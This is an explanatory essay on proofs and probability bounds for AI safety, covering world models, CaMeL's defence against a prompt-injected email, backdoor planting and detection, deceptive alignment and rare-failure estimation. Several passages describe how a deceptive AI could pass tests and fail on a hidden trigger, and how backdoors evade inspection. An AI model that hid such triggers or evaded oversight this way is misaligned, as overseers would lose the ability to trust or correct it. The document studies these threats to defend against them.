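If the pump is off, the reading was below 90 cm, so the true level was below 92 cm and will be below 95 cm a minute later. If the pump is on, the level falls by at least 2 cm. A tank that starts below 95 cm therefore stays below 95 cm. The controller could be a neural network, if a verifier can prove that it turns the pump on at every reading of 90 cm or more.

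In reality, the pump can jam and a storm can bring more than 3 cm per minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (this ε is unrelated to privacy), a system proved safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed chance of avoiding an overflow is 99.86% for a day, 95.8% for a month and 59% for a year. The true chance is probably higher, since many errors in the model don't lead to an overflow. But ε is an estimate based on rainfall records and experience with pumps. If it should have been one in 100,000, the guarantee for a year falls to 0.5%.

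Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before extending its use. Repeating the same proof every month would leave the yearly figure at 59%. An inspection that catches a worn pump before it jams would lower ε and so improve the yearly figure.

### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure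 rate from 50% to 40%.

Biology is harder still. Dickson thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thinks such proofs would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

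Even a perfect proof might describe a different machine from the one in use. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival countries or companies could check each other's proofs with very little trust. Dickson replies that someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser must also confirm that the machine in the room matches it, down to the wiring. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't make that check.

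Dalrymple and colleagues answer the modelling objection partly by making the model deliberately vague. To model a pedestrian, engineers can specify a set of things she might do and require the proof to hold for all of them, without predicting which she will choose. This works as long as her real behaviour is in the set, but a larger set makes the car drive more cautiously. A car that allows for anyone on the pavement to leap in front of it at any moment can hardly drive through a town. If the car detects that an assumption has failed, it can switch to a simpler backup controller, which must be able to stop a moving car safely.

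They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true. Their weaker argument is that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans. Such a system needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

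Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson would find the proposal much more reasonable if it promised only rough estimates of failure rates, like those engineers calculate for bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does allow a limit on the probability of failure, like the 59% for the tank. Such a limit can be useful, but it doesn't prove that the tank won't overflow.

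### Can anyone specify harm?

The tank has an easy specification, but Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so it is unclear what a ban on misinformation should cover. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a program that sends a database server a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To prove the program harmless, its developer would have to specify every way it could break something elsewhere.

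An approximate definition of harm may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm can work well in normal situations and fail once a capable AI system optimises for it. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Young shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But NP-completeness alone doesn't make a problem unsolvable in practice. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet three tools solved all 186 of the aircraft problems in the previous section.

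One remedy is to specify what the whole system must do. Nobody can define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can require the car to keep a certain distance from people. Another is to prove a narrower property. A second commenter complained that Dickson had attacked the idea of proving arbitrary DNA harmless, when Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Their paper proposes both. The narrow version needs a list of forbidden sequences and a machine that reliably checks sequences against it, which is feasible but wouldn't stop a new pathogen. The broad version has to limit the risk from any sequence, and all of Dickson's objections apply to it.

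In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says his main concern is protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wants engineers to design software and hardware to be verifiable, which is much easier than verifying existing systems. An untrusted AI system could then supply a design and a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a small example in which researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically converted the method it had learned into Python code, and proved the method correct for all numbers.

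The critics have few objections to verified software. Dickson recommends it for the AI systems that may soon run power plants and water treatment. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also broadly favours it, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He or she expects that a developer who built only verified tools could not compete with general AI systems.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

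The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into this approach, with Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explained that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees. The programme has funded work on formal verification, the mathematics of combining models, and how such systems would fit into society.

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would expand its mathematical tools. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so there was less reason to build specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* reports that £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools. It also concludes that countries are now less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper, a process for checking a powerful AI system's proposals before anyone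 acts on them. The programme therefore gives more weight to making society resilient.

ARIA now plans to demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA still accepts proposals for the programme and reviews them every quarter, but expects to fund only a few.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice given the objections, because much of the relevant world is software, which engineers can describe exactly. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but doubted it would help as much with models and specifications. Better AI provers don't remove that difficulty for biology or politics, but they should help more with software, where proofs are a larger part of the work.

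### Safety in the limit and at every training step

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to prove results about harm without a detailed world model written by engineers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training rewards it for matching the evidence and never for the effects of its answers. For example, if forecasting a bank run would cause one, the predictor gets no reward for making its forecast come true.

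A guardrail uses the same predictor to check each answer. It estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

Let $P$ be the ideal predictor, which draws exactly the conclusions that the data and its prior beliefs justify. Let $a(Q)$ be the total increase in the log-odds of harm from deploying a predictor $Q$ behind the guardrail, as judged by $P$. The first result concerns the limit of endless training:

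$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a(Q_t) = a(P) \le A,$$

where $Q_t$ is the predictor after $t$ training steps and $A$ is the acceptable increase. The result assumes that training converges to the ideal predictor and that the ideal predictor is safe behind its guardrail.

The second assumption is substantial because small increases can add up over many answers, just as epsilons add up over repeated data releases. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

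The limit also provides no date by which the predictor becomes safe. Training could pass through dangerous predictors on the way, and developers always stop after finitely many steps. The main theorem therefore covers every step:

$$P[Q_t \text{ is dangerous}] \le C \cdot R.$$

A predictor is dangerous if $a(Q)$ exceeds $A$. If we sort all possible predictors into bands by training error, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every step.

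The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on $R$ and $C$ being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 badly judged replies each. If a predictor had a 1% chance of making each error independently, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and it could be badly misleading, because a single flaw, such as underestimating the risk to lonely people, might cause all 10,000 errors and bring the chance closer to 1%.

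They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. But dangerous predictors might share some feature that training happens to favour. In practice, researchers cannot calculate either number directly. They could disprove a claimed value of $R$ by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. Random sampling is little help, because an untrained network practically never predicts as well as a trained one.

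Even if $C \cdot R$ were small, the theorem would limit only the harm from coordinated errors inside the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or AI agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also measures danger by what the ideal predictor would predict, so it doesn't count a hazard that leaves no trace in the data.

### An agent that hands over control

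*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that acts to earn as much reward as possible and can hand control to a mentor, such as a trusted person or AI system. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that they could fall to a large negative number, −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it believes that a strange new plan could raise them only slightly but could also lower them to −L.

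Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that its rewards will be −L from now on. The average reward it expects is then at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)p.$$

The mentor takes over whenever the AI system's expected reward is −1 or lower. With L = 1,999, this happens by the time $p$ reaches 0.1%.

The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe. These include worlds where everything is fine until some particular event happens for the first time, followed by disaster. The agent gives such a world more weight if a short program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the shortest such program has $K$ bits and

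$$L \ge 2^{K+c}$$

for a fixed constant $c$, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative until a mentor has caused it.

The theorem covers every sufficiently simple event, including those nobody thought of, so nobody has to specify which events are harmful. The same guarantee also blocks good events that no mentor has ever brought about. The event must be recognisable from the agent's record of its actions and observations, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that the agent can't see.

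The result assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers and that the mentors never cause the harmful event. L must also double with each additional bit in the program that recognises the event, so a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, needs an L of at least $10^{30}$. The proved limit on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. With L that large, the limit is too high to show that the agent would ever act much on its own.

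Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that these takeovers become rare, but this can take a long time. Under their schedule, with an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

No computer can run this agent exactly, because it has to consider infinitely many programs. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem is evidence that caution about novelty can work in principle, but it doesn't yet guarantee the safety of any real system.

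### Proving what an agent can send

An attacker can hide instructions in a message to an AI agent that reads email and sends files, and the agent may follow them. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, a defence that doesn't depend on the language model recognising the attack.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to her colleague Sam, and an attacker has emailed her to say that Sam's address has changed.

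1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find Sam's address, fetch the report, send it.
2. A second model reads the emails to find the address. It can't send anything or change the program. Here the attacker fools it, and it returns the wrong address.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
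4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a security policy. The report is for staff only and the address belongs to an outsider, so it refuses.

The argument for safety covers every possible email, because it allows for any output from the second model. It needs no model of Sam, the attacker or the harm that a leak would do. This puts it close to the top of the world-model scale, where a property holds in every possible world. Unlike the guarantee for the water tank, it doesn't weaken with each step. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for such agents, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84%.

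CaMeL's guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, correct labels and a policy that forbids the right things. If the policy asks the user to approve too many actions, she may start approving them without looking. An attacker can also leak information indirectly, for example through how long the program takes. CaMeL doesn't stop a malicious email from producing a false summary, because showing the user a summary is allowed.

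A narrow proof works best when an AI system can cause the harm only through an action that software controls, such as sending a file, spending money, deleting data or ordering DNA. The developer can then define the forbidden action exactly and block it, whatever the system intended. When the harm depends on the meaning of a permitted action, as with bad medical advice, the developer can't isolate it this way and may have to rely on an estimate of its probability.

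Even there, a narrow proof can limit the damage. Suppose a bank proves that its agent can never pay out more than £500 a day from a customer's account. The agent may still make foolish payments. The bank can estimate how often that happens, and if the estimate is wrong, the customer still loses at most £500 a day.

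## Are rare exceptions acceptable when the AI system itself may be the adversary?

The bank can rely on an estimate of how often its agent makes foolish payments because the proof guarantees that each payment is small. If one payment in a million is foolish, a billion payments will include about a thousand foolish ones, and the bank can refund them all at £500 each for £500,000. The same failure rate would be far too high for actions that could cause a catastrophe. To keep the risk of any catastrophe below 1% over a billion such actions, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 100 billion.

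Both calculations treat failures as random. An AI system that wanted to cause harm could behave well in every test, then fail when failure would do the most damage.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a situation, developers need the system to behave well only on average, over a period much longer than it takes them to collect new data and retrain it. If the system handles a new kind of request badly, they can correct it before the losses become serious.

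His formal target is that the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, should grow no faster than

$$\rho k\sqrt{T},$$

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, if ρ is £1, $k$ is 100 and $T$ is 100 million, the loss is at most about £1 million, or a penny per decision. With 100 times as many decisions, it falls to a tenth of a penny per decision. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for convex losses. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has no proof. If a single decision can destroy everything the developers care about, ρ is so large that the bound is worthless.

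Low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of changes, each too small for people to understand. His definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people, which is hard to establish for a system with broad access to a company's computers.

In a high-stakes situation, a single action can be catastrophic. The note *low vs high stakes alignment* sets the goal of performing about as well as the best system that never causes a catastrophe. Catastrophic answers to artificial inputs during training do no harm, so developers can use them to teach the system what to avoid. According to the note, the high-stakes problem isn't strictly harder than the low-stakes one, because it leaves out harm that builds up slowly.

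### Failures that random tests miss

Random tests almost never find a secret trigger, such as the string of letters in the section on audits. If the trigger is a particular 64-bit string, a random 64-bit string matches it with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but anyone who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

Probabilistic robustness has the same weakness here, except that the AI system itself may choose when to fail. Researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. The trigger for bad behavior could be a date, a news story or access to a real bank account. Testers can fake many such triggers, but not all. For example, a system could wait for the factors of a large number that nobody can yet factor. A trigger that never occurs in tests may be common after release, so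 a low average failure rate in tests is weak evidence of how the system will behave later.

### Undetectable backdoors

Inspecting a model, like testing it, can fail to find a trigger, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell this service to applicants.

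Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectability. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, and no efficient algorithm can find even one application on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The company achieves this by adding a check for a digital signature, the tool software makers use to prove that an update is genuine. The classifier changes its answer only if the small details of an application contain a valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so even someone who has seen many backdoored applications can't create a new one.

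The white-box version is much stronger. The company runs the agreed training method correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank receives the complete classifier, the training data and the random numbers supposedly used in training. Even with all of this, no efficient algorithm can determine whether the classifier has a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

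"Undetectable" therefore means that finding the backdoor would take too much computation, not that the classifier contains no trace of it. One white-box construction relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Another relies on it being hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. If someone found a fast method for these problems, the proofs would no longer apply. The white-box results cover only two simple kinds of model, both built on random features. The black-box result covers any classifier, but someone who examined the network might notice the signature check.

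The white-box result also limits what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, but an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. An efficient verifier that certified the honest classifiers would be unsound, because it would have to certify the backdoored ones about as often. Otherwise, it could be used to detect the backdoor. A sound, efficient verifier would therefore have to return "unknown" for nearly all the honest classifiers.

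Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them. This works only if the bank knows which training method it wants. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt the key, but the bank must know roughly how large the company's changes are, and a company that knows about the noise can plan for it.

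### Defence when the trigger is random

The defender's task is easier if the attacker can't choose the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs.

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
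3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share ε of inputs. (This ε is unrelated to privacy.)
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The order of these steps matters because an attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an original function that already had an oddity there, then a "backdoored" one with the oddity somewhere else. The defender could not tell which was the original.

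With unlimited computing power, the defender can collect examples of how the received function behaves, train a fresh copy on them, and check whether the copy gives the same answer on the suspicious input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will rarely appear in the examples, so the copy tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

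$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defence therefore works when the backdoor is much rarer than one input in $d$.

A trigger's rarity hides it from random tests, but it helps this defender, who already has the suspicious input. For the 64-bit trigger, the steps of the proof give the defender about a 99% chance of winning, even if $d$ is 10¹⁶. But each vote would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ examples, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time.

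If an efficient algorithm can learn every function of a given type, the defender can use it in place of the slow one, so functions that are easy to learn are also easy to defend. Defence can be even easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree checks bits of its input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches any particular leaf $k$ checks deep with probability $2^{-k}$. If the original tree and the backdoored tree both answered the trigger within 30 checks, they would disagree on at least one input in $2^{60}$. If the backdoor is rarer than that, at least one of the trees must need more than 30 checks on the trigger. An original tree with 1,000 leaves needs more than 30 checks for fewer than one random input in a million, so the defender can flag any input that needs more than 30.

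Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs. The attacker can use obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This hides the program's special treatment of the trigger, even from a defender who has the trigger and the whole program.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nothing forces a deceptive system to use a random trigger. Retraining is also an unsatisfying defence, since a similar training process produced the deception and might produce it again. They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, which examines how the function computed its answer. A developer can also examine the whole training process, which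 the defender in the game cannot do. In the proof about obfuscation, the key used to build the original function would be enough to expose the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) places a different limit on the attacker, who can influence training only through the labels on examples that mark which inputs are triggers. If the model can learn the secret rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it.

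Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fit this result. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when it was a random cryptographic key. The defender still needs examples of triggers, and may have none before the first attack. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. A company that lets an AI system write and run its training code may be giving the system that control, much as the bank gave it to the dishonest company.

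### Estimating the probability of a failure

Some researchers look for evidence that is weaker than a proof but can still account for failures that no test has found. One example is a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity from the structure of a system, treating its parts as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a general theory of such arguments in 2022.

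For example, suppose a model causes a disaster only when two internal signals are both on. The first is on for one input in 10,000 and the second for one in 100,000. From these rates alone, a proof can show only that the probability of disaster is at most one in 100,000, because the signals might always occur together. A heuristic argument multiplies the two rates to get an estimate of one in a billion. That could be 10,000 times too low if the signals are linked, as they might well be in a system that was planning to cause the disaster. A good method would have to detect the link in the network's weights and correct the estimate.

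Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or computer code. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would probably not produce such a token even once.

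One approach, importance sampling, draws from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$P_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right].$$

If a failure requires one particular word out of 50,000, the tester can include that word in half the tests and count each failure as 1/25,000 of a failure. The tester still has to find inputs that cause the failure.

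The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to events that never occurred in the sample. The better of two such methods splits the activity for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into over four billion artificial ones, and it doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure.

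Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton expect importance sampling to fail when the trigger is hard to find. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random immediately gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. However, this kind of estimate would miss a deliberate exception unless the method also found it by examining the code.

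Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive alignment by testing the model on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. Their experiments covered only single tokens, and they note that real catastrophes would probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

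Importance sampling also often returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Their own method starts with samples of typical internal activity, and at each stage it keeps the samples closest to causing the failure and varies them. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

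The newer method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias. But a tendency to overestimate on small models doesn't prove that the next estimate will be too high, so neither method provides an upper bound.

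The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims higher, and its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to withstand attack, because training would reward the model as much for fooling it as for becoming safe. Christiano, who is running ARC again, calls its research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

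The bet rests on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. As stated in the FAR.AI talk *Low probability estimation*, whatever random sampling can estimate, a method based on the network's structure can estimate at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) confirms this for the average output of one simple type of network, using a method that is substantially more efficient than sampling. However, these networks are untrained and have random weights, which makes them the easiest case for assuming independence, since nothing has organised their parts to work together. Merely matching sampling would also not be enough for safety, because sampling misses the 64-bit trigger.

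### Proofs based on understanding a network

A compact proof gives a true bound on a model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They found that each network attends far more to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most attention. This explanation let them prove, without running the networks on all 16.8 million possible inputs, that the networks are usually right.

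| Method of proof | Calculations, roughly | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into its three main paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation to group similar inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

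The last result is so low because small errors add up. If 100 parts of a calculation can each be off by 1, a proof must allow for a total error of 100. When the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is usually around 10. A heuristic argument could use the smaller figure, and Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the proofs this way. The relaxed version would no longer cover a network whose errors all push in the same direction.

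Even the strict version provides little assurance about a failure an adversary chooses, because it bounds only average accuracy. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify the inputs that cause them. A model with a backdoor on a single input could easily satisfy that bound.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate these proofs, which researchers previously had to write by hand for each model. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity in many layers of a network as a combination of simpler features. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type but a vacuous one for the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses neural network verifiers to find small parts of image classifiers that provably agree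 with the whole network. They agree on every input in a continuous region, so this is a worst-case result within that region only.

### Is it reasonable to demand a worst-case guarantee?

The argument for allowing no exceptions is that if a capable system is looking for one, the exceptions matter most, and an average over random inputs gives them almost no weight.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, replies that the demand is impossible to meet. As AI systems become more capable, they can do more damage, so the acceptable error rate approaches zero. But checking that a system is safe is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Yao argues that this remains true even if some error is acceptable. Developers would then have to limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk they can't verify, or find a new approach to safety.

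Yao goes too far in concluding that no AI system can meet the standards of safety-critical engineering. As with the NP-completeness results in the previous section, a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable for many useful systems. But nobody can yet verify a large language model, so Yao's conclusion still holds in practice for the systems that cause the most concern.

A better reason to relax the demand is that a real AI system has less power than the adversary in a worst-case proof. For instance, it has to distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from tests. If it mistakes 1% of realistic tests for real opportunities, its chance of passing 1,000 of them is about 0.004%. Some process must also produce its trigger, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, although they consider a less formal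 kind much more plausible.

These limits are real but not very dependable. A system can wait for stronger evidence that it is not being tested, such as the factors of that large number, and so almost never mistake a test for real use. Copies of the same model can also act together without communicating, because they respond to the same cue in the same way. Designers of encryption can safely ignore attackers who would need 2¹²⁸ steps, but nobody has shown a comparable margin for AI systems. The next model may also be better at telling tests from real use, so an argument based on these limits needs new evidence for every new model.

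For an action that could be catastrophic on its own, a low average failure rate isn't enough if the system might be choosing when to fail. The developer needs a worst-case guarantee for that action, or should not give the system the power to take it. A narrow guarantee, such as the bank's limit on payments, is often feasible when a complete one is not. If the remaining decisions are then low-stakes, the developer can tolerate rare failures among them as long as someone notices the losses and can still retrain the system.
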